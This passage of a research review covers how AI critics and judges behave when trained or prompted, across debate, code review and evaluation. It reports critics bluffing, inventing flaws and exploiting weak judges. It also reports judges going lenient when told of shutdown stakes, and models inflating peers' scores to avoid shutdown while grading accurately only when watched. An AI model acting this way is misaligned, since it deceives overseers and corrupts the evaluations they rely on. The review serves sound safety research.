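Another approach rewards the critic for each real fault it finds. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic must name one likely fault in the policy's work, such as a false statement in a biography or a test case that a program will fail. An external validator then checks the statement or runs the test. The critic earns 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't, and the policy earns the opposite score.

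Here the critic's average reward is the chance that the fault it names is real. It gains nothing by approving bad work, because approval isn't an option, and it should name the most likely fault, even if it's only 10% likely to be real. The external check also removes any reward for inventing faults, which CriticGPT sometimes did. But the critic has to name a fault even when the work is flawless. The check makes this harmless in training, but a team that used the critic without one would get constant false alarms.

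The method worked well on biographies, where a tool checked statements against Wikipedia. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 87% and needed almost six times as many checks. The gains depended on the results of the check. In a run that replaced those results with random labels, a smaller model ended up slightly less accurate than when it started.

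*RLAC* also includes runs with a frozen critic. On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The policy had probably learned to pass the kinds of tests that the frozen critic tended to write. A general improvement in the policy would also leave fewer errors to find, but this is a less likely explanation because the policy facing the trained critic ended up slightly better, with 93.3% of its programs passing against 92.1%, and that critic still found errors more often.

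A critic rewarded for finding faults also needs a penalty for unnecessary critiques. In experiments for *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many critiques. A measure that also penalized the unnecessary ones worked better for a while, but later in training the model began to repeat the same critique over and over.

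### Advice from weaker critics

A critic might also be useful even if it can't judge the work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a weak model only to point a stronger one in a useful direction, for example by suggesting that it check a boundary case. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B got 40% right by itself and Qwen3-8B got 72%. With the smaller model's criticism, the larger one got 75%. The gain was bigger on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where a different pair of models went from 62% to 72%.

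Part of that gain seems to have come from the chance to revise itself, rather than the content of the criticism, as with the TheoremQA results. Jin and colleagues gave the strong model the worst critiques they could find, choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one where possible. The model still scored 68% on IFEval, compared with 62% when it had no critique.

Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a separate check for relevance and usefulness. They then trained the strong model to answer without the critique as it would have answered with it. Its average score rose from 62% to 69% on IFEval. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 38% to 43% but fell back to 39% by the last epoch. This training did not reward the critic, so it gave the critic no incentive to stay silent. The filter could still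 favor bland criticism unless the usefulness check catches it, because a comment that the strong model ignores passes the correctness test whenever the first answer was right.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, addressed this problem by scoring the whole exchange. Their judge checks whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the policy follows the advice, and whether that part of the work improves. A critic gets no credit for an improvement it didn't cause, and one that finds nothing to criticize would presumably score badly. On creative writing and research reports, an 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way beat an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic, as well as critics rewarded only for the critique or only for the revised text. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025)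 relies on preferences between revised responses, a simpler signal that does not assess the critique directly.

The weak point in Kim and colleagues' method is that the judge is a language model, and nothing independent confirms that the flaws the critic identifies are real. Alternately training the critic and the policy raised the policy's score on a writing benchmark from 72.3 to 76.7, but a model graded that benchmark too.

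A simple control for all these experiments is to let the policy try again without criticism. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) includes this control for AI agents that shop on a simulated website or carry out simulated science tasks. Revising with a critic's help earned more reward than a fresh attempt with the same computing budget, and the advantage was larger late in training. The critic was training alongside the policy, and its advice evidently stayed useful.

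### Critics rewarded for approval

Rewarding a critic for pleasing the people who read its comments would be the most direct way to soften it. There is very little direct evidence on this, because published experiments on training critics mostly use answer keys, tests or AI judges. The evidence about approval comes mainly from chatbots and commercial code reviewers.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became sycophantic, too ready to agree with and flatter its users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once and GPT-4o was working as an assistant, not a critic, the case shows only that rewarding approval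 can pull a model toward sycophancy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy if agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highly rewarded ones before training starts. A critic would meet this condition if readers gave their best ratings disproportionately to reviews that approve the work. But the evidence that preference training makes chatbots sycophantic is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this is partly a measurement problem. Researchers often count how many answers a model changes when a user disagrees. That number depends on both how strongly the user's opinion influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer initially, and later training mostly changes the firmness. Testing a critic by arguing with its verdicts will have the same problem.

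Companies that sell AI code review already collect approval data on a large scale. GitHub tunes its reviewer using thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether developers resolve the issues it raises. The company says "silence is better than noise", and the reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews. GitHub also tests the reviewer against known code issues, which could reveal softening, but its account doesn't include how many issues the reviewer misses. Atlassian trained a separate model to predict which AI review comments will lead to a code change, and uses it to decide which comments to prioritize. That could lead to fewer comments in reviews without changing the critic itself.

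When a critic's reward comes from reactions to its comments, a code reviewer isn't penalized for missing a bug, because there is no comment for anyone to vote down. Even the revision reward doesn't have this gap, since a critic that misses an error in a math answer loses reward when the answer stays wrong.

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and found that developers accepted 36.4% of them. Suppose a reviewer gained a point for each comment developers accepted and lost a point for each one they didn't. At that acceptance rate, it would lose an average of 0.27 points per comment, so a reviewer that couldn't predict which comments developers would accept would do best to post none. This reward would also penalize some true objections, because a comment that developers don't accept may still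 be correct.

CodeRabbit has warned that a reviewer trained on emoji reactions would become cautious and flatter developers. The company offers no experiment to support this, and it has a product to sell. Developers could test the claim fairly easily by training two copies of a reviewer, one on reactions and one on confirmed bugs, and comparing how many known bugs each catches before and after training.

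## What happens when critics are rewarded for winning

The critics in the last section could often get a higher reward by staying silent when they were unsure. In debate training, a critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the work, so it has very little reason to stay silent. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge rejects a correct solution 2% of the time when the critic concedes and 10% of the time when the critic objects. Objecting then brings five times the average reward of conceding, even if the critic is certain that the solution is right. Conceding brings a higher reward only if a weak objection would make the judge trust the solution more than a concession would.

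Rewarding critics for winning should prevent softening. But a critic that objects to everything may persuade the judge to reject good work, and the policy then learns from wrong verdicts. Researchers have only recently trained capable models this way, and their results differ on how much harm the critic does.

### Debate experiments before 2025

The 2018 debate proposal included a small experiment in which agents took turns revealing parts of an image, which helped a judge with a limited view classify it. Most later experiments tested whether debate helped the judge but did not train the debaters to win. Kenton and colleagues review this work and list several disappointing results. In 2022, debates between people did not significantly improve judges' answers to hard questions about short stories. In 2023, debates helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

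Debate results in 2024 were better when the judge couldn't read the story and had to rely on passages the debaters quoted, and more mixed when the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge getting better at checking an answer.

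A 2023 attempt to train debaters produced no significant gain. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on debates against copies of itself. One debater defended the right answer to a question about a story, and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only their arguments and quotations. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

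Arnesen and colleagues also trained a "consultant", a model that argues for one answer with no opponent. The judge did not get more accurate as the consultant got better at persuading it. Before fine-tuning, the judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the right answer in only half the cases.

These debaters had to defend whichever answer they were given, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers. A developer who uses debate for training would want to know that.

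### A critic that stopped conceding

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2026. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles. It solved competition math problems as the policy and argued against the solutions as the critic. The two roles shared weights but had different instructions, and each supplied about half of the training data. Both could reason privately before writing anything the judge would see.

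The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with frozen weights. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The policy's reward was its share of the judge's votes, r, and the critic's was 1 − r. The critic also lost reward for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

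To see whether the judge was still telling right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues compared its verdicts with the answer key using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. The table below applies the formula to invented judges who each see 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones.

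| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 54 | 6 | 8 | 32 | 0.71 |
| Lenient judge | 54 | 6 | 22 | 18 | 0.40 |
| Harsh judge | 30 | 30 | 4 | 36 | 0.41 |

A falling MCC can therefore mean that the judge has become either too lenient or too harsh. The policy's reward helps distinguish these cases, because it tends to rise when the judge is too lenient and fall when the judge is too harsh.

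Without a critic, MCC fell steadily while the policy's reward rose, which suggests leniency. Accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and MCC held steady for much longer. A policy rewarded directly from the answer key peaked at 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's reward and training on the answer key.

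The gain at the peak was only about two points. What happened afterwards matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see the peak and won't know when to stop. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about tasks such as open-ended research, which have no answer key.

The comparison calls for some caution. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes their statistics overconfident. They also trained debate at a quarter of the learning rate, to keep the two roles stable, and gave only half of the data to the policy's solutions. Slower training could explain part of the delay in exploiting the judge, but it less obviously explains the higher peak.

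The judge's behavior also changed in the runs without a critic, even though its weights were frozen. Its visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial. The change must have come from the solutions it was reading, but someone who read only its responses might have concluded that the judge itself had softened. With a critic present, the judge kept working through solutions step by step.

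The critic changed in the opposite direction from the conservative critics in the last section. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even though its usual instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker", to confirm correct solutions, and to treat misleading the judge as a failure. Kenton and colleagues also tried asking for the strongest case against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both sets of instructions.

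Some of the critic's objections were good. One problem was to find the smallest possible value of an expression involving three positive numbers. The policy worked out a lower limit for one part of the expression and assumed the numbers could reach it. The critic pointed out that an equation that needed three real solutions had only one at this limit, so no three positive numbers could reach it. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the answer.

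In another case, the policy correctly found both values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. The critic still claimed that the policy had made a decisive error in handling a special case. The judge checked the solution, found no error and accepted it. By this stage the critic mainly either pointed out steps that the policy really had skipped or quibbled over the wording of the problem. Quibbling sometimes won the critic a vote or two but seldom a majority.

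Even a true objection could be irrelevant here, because the verdict depended only on the final answer, and a policy can skip a step and still get the answer right. When the judge finds a real gap in the reasoning, it has to solve the problem itself to determine whether the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues note that this is harder than finding a single error, which is all the judge has to do in the theory of debate.

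### What happened without a word limit

The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, the critic's responses grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the research that accuracy then collapsed.

The acceptance-rate formula in the second section helps explain why this should hurt the policy. With a fixed judge, each extra point of accuracy raises the policy's reward in proportion to

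true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate.

For the good judge in the table, this difference is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. For the harsh judge, it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so right answers still earn more than wrong ones, even though the judge rejects half of them. If the critic wins every time, both rates are zero and a right answer earns no more than a wrong one. Training then no longer reinforces correct solutions, and random changes or small quirks of the judge can make the policy worse at solving problems it could solve before.

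Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules of the debate restrain it. They attribute part of the critic's advantage to going second, because it can tailor its attack to a particular solution, while the policy has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Such rules reduce this advantage, but they may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error, which the judge would then miss.

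Even within the limits, the critic used emphatic formatting and demanded that the judge reject solutions for flaws it claimed were catastrophic. At 150 words it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the policy's accuracy stayed stable.

Kenton and colleagues do not regard a lying critic as a failure in itself. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the case is just. After training, a developer would keep only the policy's first answer and discard the critic. Their position is reasonable if the only aim is to train a policy. But a team that kept the critic to review code would have a reviewer that almost never approved anything, and would have to check which of its objections were real.

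### Weaker judges and more dishonest critics

A judge that can't solve the problem itself has to rely more on the debaters' claims. To test this, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

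The judge's verdicts still stayed more reliable with a critic than without one, and they were most reliable when the policy could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the policy became nearly as accurate as it did with the stronger judge and a critic. The policy, too, resorted to emphatic formatting and accusations in its rebuttals, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, a rebuttal made no difference, probably because that judge's verdicts were already reliable.

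In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told the policy to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction as well, and peak accuracy recovered to about the usual level. They then also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones. This critic invented errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse, yet the policy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

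The policy gains by being right as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, which can remain true even when the critic lies often. Prompting a critic to mislead is also a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead through its own training might be harder to correct.

### When the judge rejected good solutions

A similar experiment around the same time had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, the policy became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge by raising spurious objections. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, served as both policy and critic on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

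After about 50 steps of training, the judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply, mostly because it began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and this persuaded the judge. When Qwen itself served as the judge, the decline was slower and smaller. The policy's accuracy still kept rising under both judges.

In the longest version of this game, the critic spoke twice, before and after the policy's rebuttal. It learned to say in its first turn that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in its second, when the policy could no longer reply. A developer who counted only the first critiques would have seen the critic approve more and more work and might have concluded that it was softening.

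Several differences between the two experiments could explain why this judge did worse.

Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. If 90 of every 100 solutions are correct, an honest critic can win at most 10 of the 100 debates. A critic can win more only by persuading the judge to reject correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, and even at its best the policy got more than a quarter of them wrong, so their critic had more real errors to find.

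Emphatic language seemed to consistently sway Llama 3.1 8B when it was the judge. Flash Lite usually checked the mathematics and rejected most of the quibbles, but it was easily swayed too when its reasoning was turned off. A better judge seems to help, though even Flash Lite failed when critiques had no word limit.

Length is the best-supported explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic dominate when they removed its limit of 150 words per turn. The critic on MATH could write several hundred.

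The critic always spoke last both on MATH and in Kenton and colleagues' main runs, so speaking last can't be enough to ruin the judge's performance. It probably matters more when the judge is weak, since the weakened Flash Lite judge did better when the policy could answer the critic.

Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time in a single setup. The experiment on MATH also used only one random seed, so the details of the run could easily have been different with another.

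Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the policy for bad reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. The results on MATH fit this view, since the policy kept improving while the judge rejected more of its correct work. But the collapse in Kenton and colleagues' unlimited runs suggests that a judge can be harsh enough to do real damage.

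### Does the critic need to be trained?

Developers could avoid the problems of rewarding a critic for winning if an ordinary critic with good instructions helped the judge just as much. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tried to find out whether it would, without training any models.

For each of 28 problems, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge, reading each exchange and estimating the chance that the solution was right. The researchers imitated training by selecting from multiple samples, since drawing more samples is roughly like training harder. A "best-of-10" policy draws ten solutions and keeps the one the judge rates highest, while a best-of-10 critic draws ten critiques of a solution and keeps the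 one that lowers the judge's estimate the most.

Without a critic, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. With a critic added, stronger selection no longer favored wrong programs and proofs. But choosing the most damaging critiques, instead of using critiques without selecting them, made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three sets.

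Rebuttals helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on proofs. Part of the benefit of debate could come from the extra computation, so Arcadia Alignment also allowed the policy to think longer without a critic. This worked better than debate on proofs, but worse on programs and puzzles.

The group's best example of a strong critique comes from a programming problem about a random walk that starts at the center of a tree with several branches. The program has to give the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The policy had guessed a formula from one sample answer. One critique tried a few small cases, concluded that the formula matched all of them, and then argued vaguely that it had to be wrong anyway. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right.

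A stronger critique used the case of a center with two neighbors, for which the formula gives 6 steps, and claimed that the correct answer was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment describes this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on this case. But the correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first neighbor, one to return, and three more on average to reach the second. The judge was right to reject the formula, even though the critique that won gave a false number.

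The finding that critics don't need optimizing seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' results. In their preliminary tests, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and they concluded that training the critic alongside the policy was essential. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment instructed its critics not to concede. Kenton and colleagues' critic conceded often before training and may have gradually learned through reward not to.

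Selection is also weaker than training, because it can only pick among outputs the model already writes and can't carry a trick that works on one problem over to others. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges both limits. Its results were also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics. In a follow-up analysis, much of the benefit of sampling more critiques seemed to come from averaging the judge's response over them, and picking the harshest seemed to add little.

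### A critic with nothing to win

Elasky and colleagues studied critics that were not rewarded for winning and could agree with the policy if they thought it was right. They paired stronger models, which wrote the solutions and critiques, with weaker judges. For each pairing, they compared debate with consultancy, which here meant that a policy defended its own solution without a critic. They did not train any of the models.

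The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The table also shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases where it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
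| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The range in the first row comes from two versions of the judge's instructions, and the changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In the first three pairings, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points while it rejected about the same share of correct solutions as before, so the improvement didn't come from making the judge harsher on all solutions.

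Elasky and colleagues found that success was associated with two conditions: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's argument. In the two pairings that failed, the critic had no such advantage and the judge often summarized the argument instead of testing it. The pattern is plausible but not established, because the study had only five pairings and the more capable models were also the ones that succeeded. The researchers suggest measuring both conditions before using a critic to supply rewards.

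Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. They may still matter in training, where a policy whose arguments get a reply could learn to write differently. Kenton and colleagues' results with the weakened judge suggest that rebuttals sometimes matter.

These critics usually erred by approving a wrong solution. They seldom invented a flaw in a right one, especially on the puzzles. Kenton and colleagues' critic, by contrast, ended up attacking right and wrong solutions alike. The models and tasks were different, but the results are consistent with the critics' incentives. A critic with no stake in the outcome leans toward approval, while a reward for winning leads it to object more than its own assessment of the work supports.

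### Paying critics to be right

An alternative is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict, whichever side that favors. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the answer key and a frozen policy. They first rewarded the critic only for classifying solutions as right or wrong, which it learned reasonably well. They then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

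Evidently the critic could learn to recognize many wrong solutions but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The judge may have been too slow to revise its first opinion, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from. Kenton and colleagues suggest that persuading a judge of the truth is much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. If so, a critic rewarded for winning will tend to learn the easier skills first.

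Prover-estimator debate changes the game more thoroughly by replacing the critic with an estimator. It is meant to handle obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides the flaw in a false claim inside a step that is extremely hard to refute. The policy, called the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate it judges to be most wrong and splits that claim again. This repeats until the claims are simple enough to check.

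For instance, a prover might support the claim that a story's narrator stole some money by claiming that the narrator was in the house that night and had a key to the safe. If the estimator assigns the claim about the key a probability of 0.4 and the prover assigns it a probability of 1, the debate continues on whether the narrator had a key.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to play this game on questions about stories. They scored the estimator with

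−(y − p)²,

where p is its probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A true claim costs the estimator 0.36 if it says 0.4, but only 0.01 if it says 0.9. Exaggerated doubt therefore loses points, just as exaggerated confidence does. An estimator with no idea does best to say 0.5, which costs 0.25 either way.

The models barely learned under this scoring, which in principle should remove the incentive both to stay silent and to object to everything. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it hardly changed from its starting point. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5 even though it could read the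 whole story, and the prover's smaller claims drifted away from the original claim.

Guan and Hou write that the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or fell into uninformative strategies. Their measurements support only the second claim. They also call the failure structural rather than a result of scale, which is hard to establish with models this small and debates this short. Another language model checked the final claims, and its errors added noise to the rewards. Guan and Hou say the results don't refute the theory. No one has yet shown whether a capable estimator would learn to give honest probabilities.

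In ordinary debate, whether a critic raises true objections still depends on the judge. A reward of 1 − r counters softening because conceding gives up a chance to win, but it favors true objections over false ones only to the extent that the judge upholds them more often. If a judge upholds 80% of true objections and 10% of false ones, a critic gains a lot by finding a real flaw. If the judge upholds 70% of false ones instead, the critic gains little by looking for a real flaw, and a correct solution has none to find. *RLAC* avoids this by rewarding the critic only when an outside check confirms the flaw, but this works only for flaws that something other than the judge can check.

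## Leniency in review loops where no model is retrained

A critic's verdicts can soften even when nobody retrains it, because a language model's output depends on its whole context, not just the work under review. That context may include a notice about what the verdict is for, a reply from the author, the critic's own earlier messages, or a record of other agents' work. Researchers isolate these effects by keeping the flawed work the same and changing the rest of the context.

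### Telling the judge what will happen

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when told the consequences of their verdicts. The study used 1,520 fixed answers, most of them replies to harmful requests. They included safe answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and borderline replies, such as one that accurately described which household chemicals react dangerously but left out the safety advice. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1) labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

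Each judge read every answer under four sets of instructions, for 18,240 judgments in total. The baseline told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. The other three added a short notice with one sentence about consequences. The first notice said that models with low scores would be retrained, the second that models with low scores would be permanently shut down, and the third that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

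The largest change came from the DeepSeek-R1 judge, which flagged 33.1% of one set of borderline answers as unsafe under the baseline and 23.3% when the notice mentioned deployment. Average changes were between 2 and 4 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of answers flagged fell or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons on two sets of harmful requests. They calculate that the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in a thousand.

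That calculation counts "no change" as leniency. In the paper's tables, 46 of the 72 shifts are below zero, 10 are zero and 16 are above, so the number at or below zero is 56, not 58. Leaving out the zeros gives 46 of 62, which would still be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. They aren't independent, because all three notices are compared with the same baseline verdicts for each judge and group of answers. A baseline that happened to be strict would therefore produce three lenient shifts at once.

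The two sets of requests also gave very different results.

| | Fewer answers flagged | No change | More answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |

Nearly all the evidence for leniency comes from HarmBench. On WildGuard, the shifts are split close to evenly between lenient and strict, and 10 of the 16 lenient ones come from one judge, DeepSeek-V3. The count also includes safe answers and refusals, where fewer flags mean fewer false alarms. On the borderline answers, the judges flagged an average of 5.9 points fewer on HarmBench but only 1.3 points fewer on WildGuard.

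The deployment notice produced the largest shift toward leniency, although the same judge became slightly stricter on WildGuard's borderline answers. Gupta and colleagues had expected the notice to make judges stricter, since a lenient verdict could send a harmful model to millions of people. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes judges avoid conflict. The results would also fit a tendency to favor the model under evaluation, because a lenient verdict helps that model under all three notices. A reaction to longer instructions would fit too, because no control added an unrelated notice of similar length.

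They also describe the leniency as invisible, because a search of the DeepSeek-R1 judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments. The search used a fixed list of words and phrases, so it could have missed reasoning that described the stakes in other words. It also may not have worked as intended, because the list included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and oddly none of these turned up even by accident in thousands of passages about dangerous requests.

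The experiment shows that a notice can make some judges several points more lenient on some borderline material, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

Models have gone further when they worked as agents and could affect the outcome themselves. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), critics inflated the scores of weak peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. Some appeared to grade accurately when they thought people were watching and changed the scores when they thought nobody was.

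In a replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an AI agent that might be shut down. Their leniency may therefore reflect a general reluctance to cause serious harm to whoever they are judging, rather than loyalty to other AI systems. In either case, a developer can reduce the risk by not telling the critic what its verdict will lead to, though a capable critic might guess.

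### When the author argues back

Authors can often reply to a critic, and sometimes they should. A critic should withdraw an objection if the author shows it was mistaken, but not just because the author sounds confident.

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. A quarter had been rejected, and the rest were split equally among three levels of acceptance. Wang and colleagues answered each AI review with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. On a ten-point scale, Gemini's scores rose by an average of 0.42 points and GPT's by 0.65, and none fell. Wang and colleagues give the share of scores that rose as 81% in one place and 89% in another.

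Human reviewers at ICLR seem to change their scores much less often than the AI reviewers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that in 2024 and 2025, 75–81% of scores stayed the same after rebuttals and 17–23% rose. The contrast is more striking because some of those rebuttals contained real evidence. But the AI reviewers could raise a score by a fraction of a point, so the two sets of figures aren't fully comparable.

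Wang and colleagues also did not check which of the AI's objections were valid. If an AI reviewer wrongly complained that a paper lacked an experiment, raising the score after a rebuttal would be correct. Because every rebuttal was confident, the study did not measure how much scores would have risen if the reviewers had been asked to score the papers again without a rebuttal.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) describes an experiment with a better control. Fourteen AI judges assessed answers with and without an explanation. A plausible explanation lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 percentage points on average, and a deliberately persuasive one did not lower it further. Judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had themselves called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% when the explanation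 was empty, so most of the effect came from the explanation's content. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they read an explanation.

To find out whether a model gives way for good reasons, researchers have to count how often it gives up wrong answers separately from how often it gives up right ones. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, did this with eight models and multiple-choice questions. After a model answered, they challenged it with a different answer from another model. When the first answer was wrong, the challenging answer was always right. The table gives the average share of answers the models gave up.

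| Challenge | Right answers given up | Wrong answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| A formal request to consider another answer | 16% | 32% |
| The same request with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| A flat statement that "the answer should be" the other one | 76% | 93% |

The models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones under every kind of challenge, so they weren't giving in at random. But although the first and last challenges contained the same information, the blunter wording made the models nearly five times as likely to give up a right answer.

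Kim and Khashabi also showed each model its own answer and the other answer side by side and asked it to choose. This gave the largest gap between good and bad changes of answer, about 25 points, compared with 21 after a full rebuttal in conversation. GPT-4.1 gave up 13% of its right answers in the side-by-side test and 24% after a full rebuttal. One of the eight models, GPT-4o mini, did worse side by side. For the others, the results support giving the dispute to a judge in a new conversation, where the judge has not already taken either position.

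### Counting good and bad withdrawals

These models were defending answers, but a critic's objections can be counted in the same way. Xu and colleagues call the four outcomes that their reward distinguishes correction, sycophancy, robustness and boundary. Applied to a critic that faces a rebuttal, they become:

| | Critic withdraws the objection | Critic keeps the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Valid objection | Sycophancy | Robustness |
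| Mistaken objection | Correction | Boundary |

Only the top left outcome is softening. Suppose a critic raises 100 objections, 60 valid and 40 mistaken, and withdraws 30 of them after rebuttals. If 24 of those 30 were mistaken, the critic has dropped 10% of its valid objections and 60% of its mistaken ones, and the rebuttals have been useful. If it withdraws the same number but only 12 were mistaken, it has dropped 30% of each kind, and the rebuttals haven't helped it decide which objections to keep.

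A small net change in accuracy can also hide many changed answers. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-max, a large model, its accuracy on biology questions fell from 51.2% to 48.8% after criticism. The model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 7% of the questions, so it must also have corrected a wrong answer on nearly 5%. For training, they mixed hostile, neutral and supportive feedback so that the model being trained could not learn to change or keep an answer based on tone.

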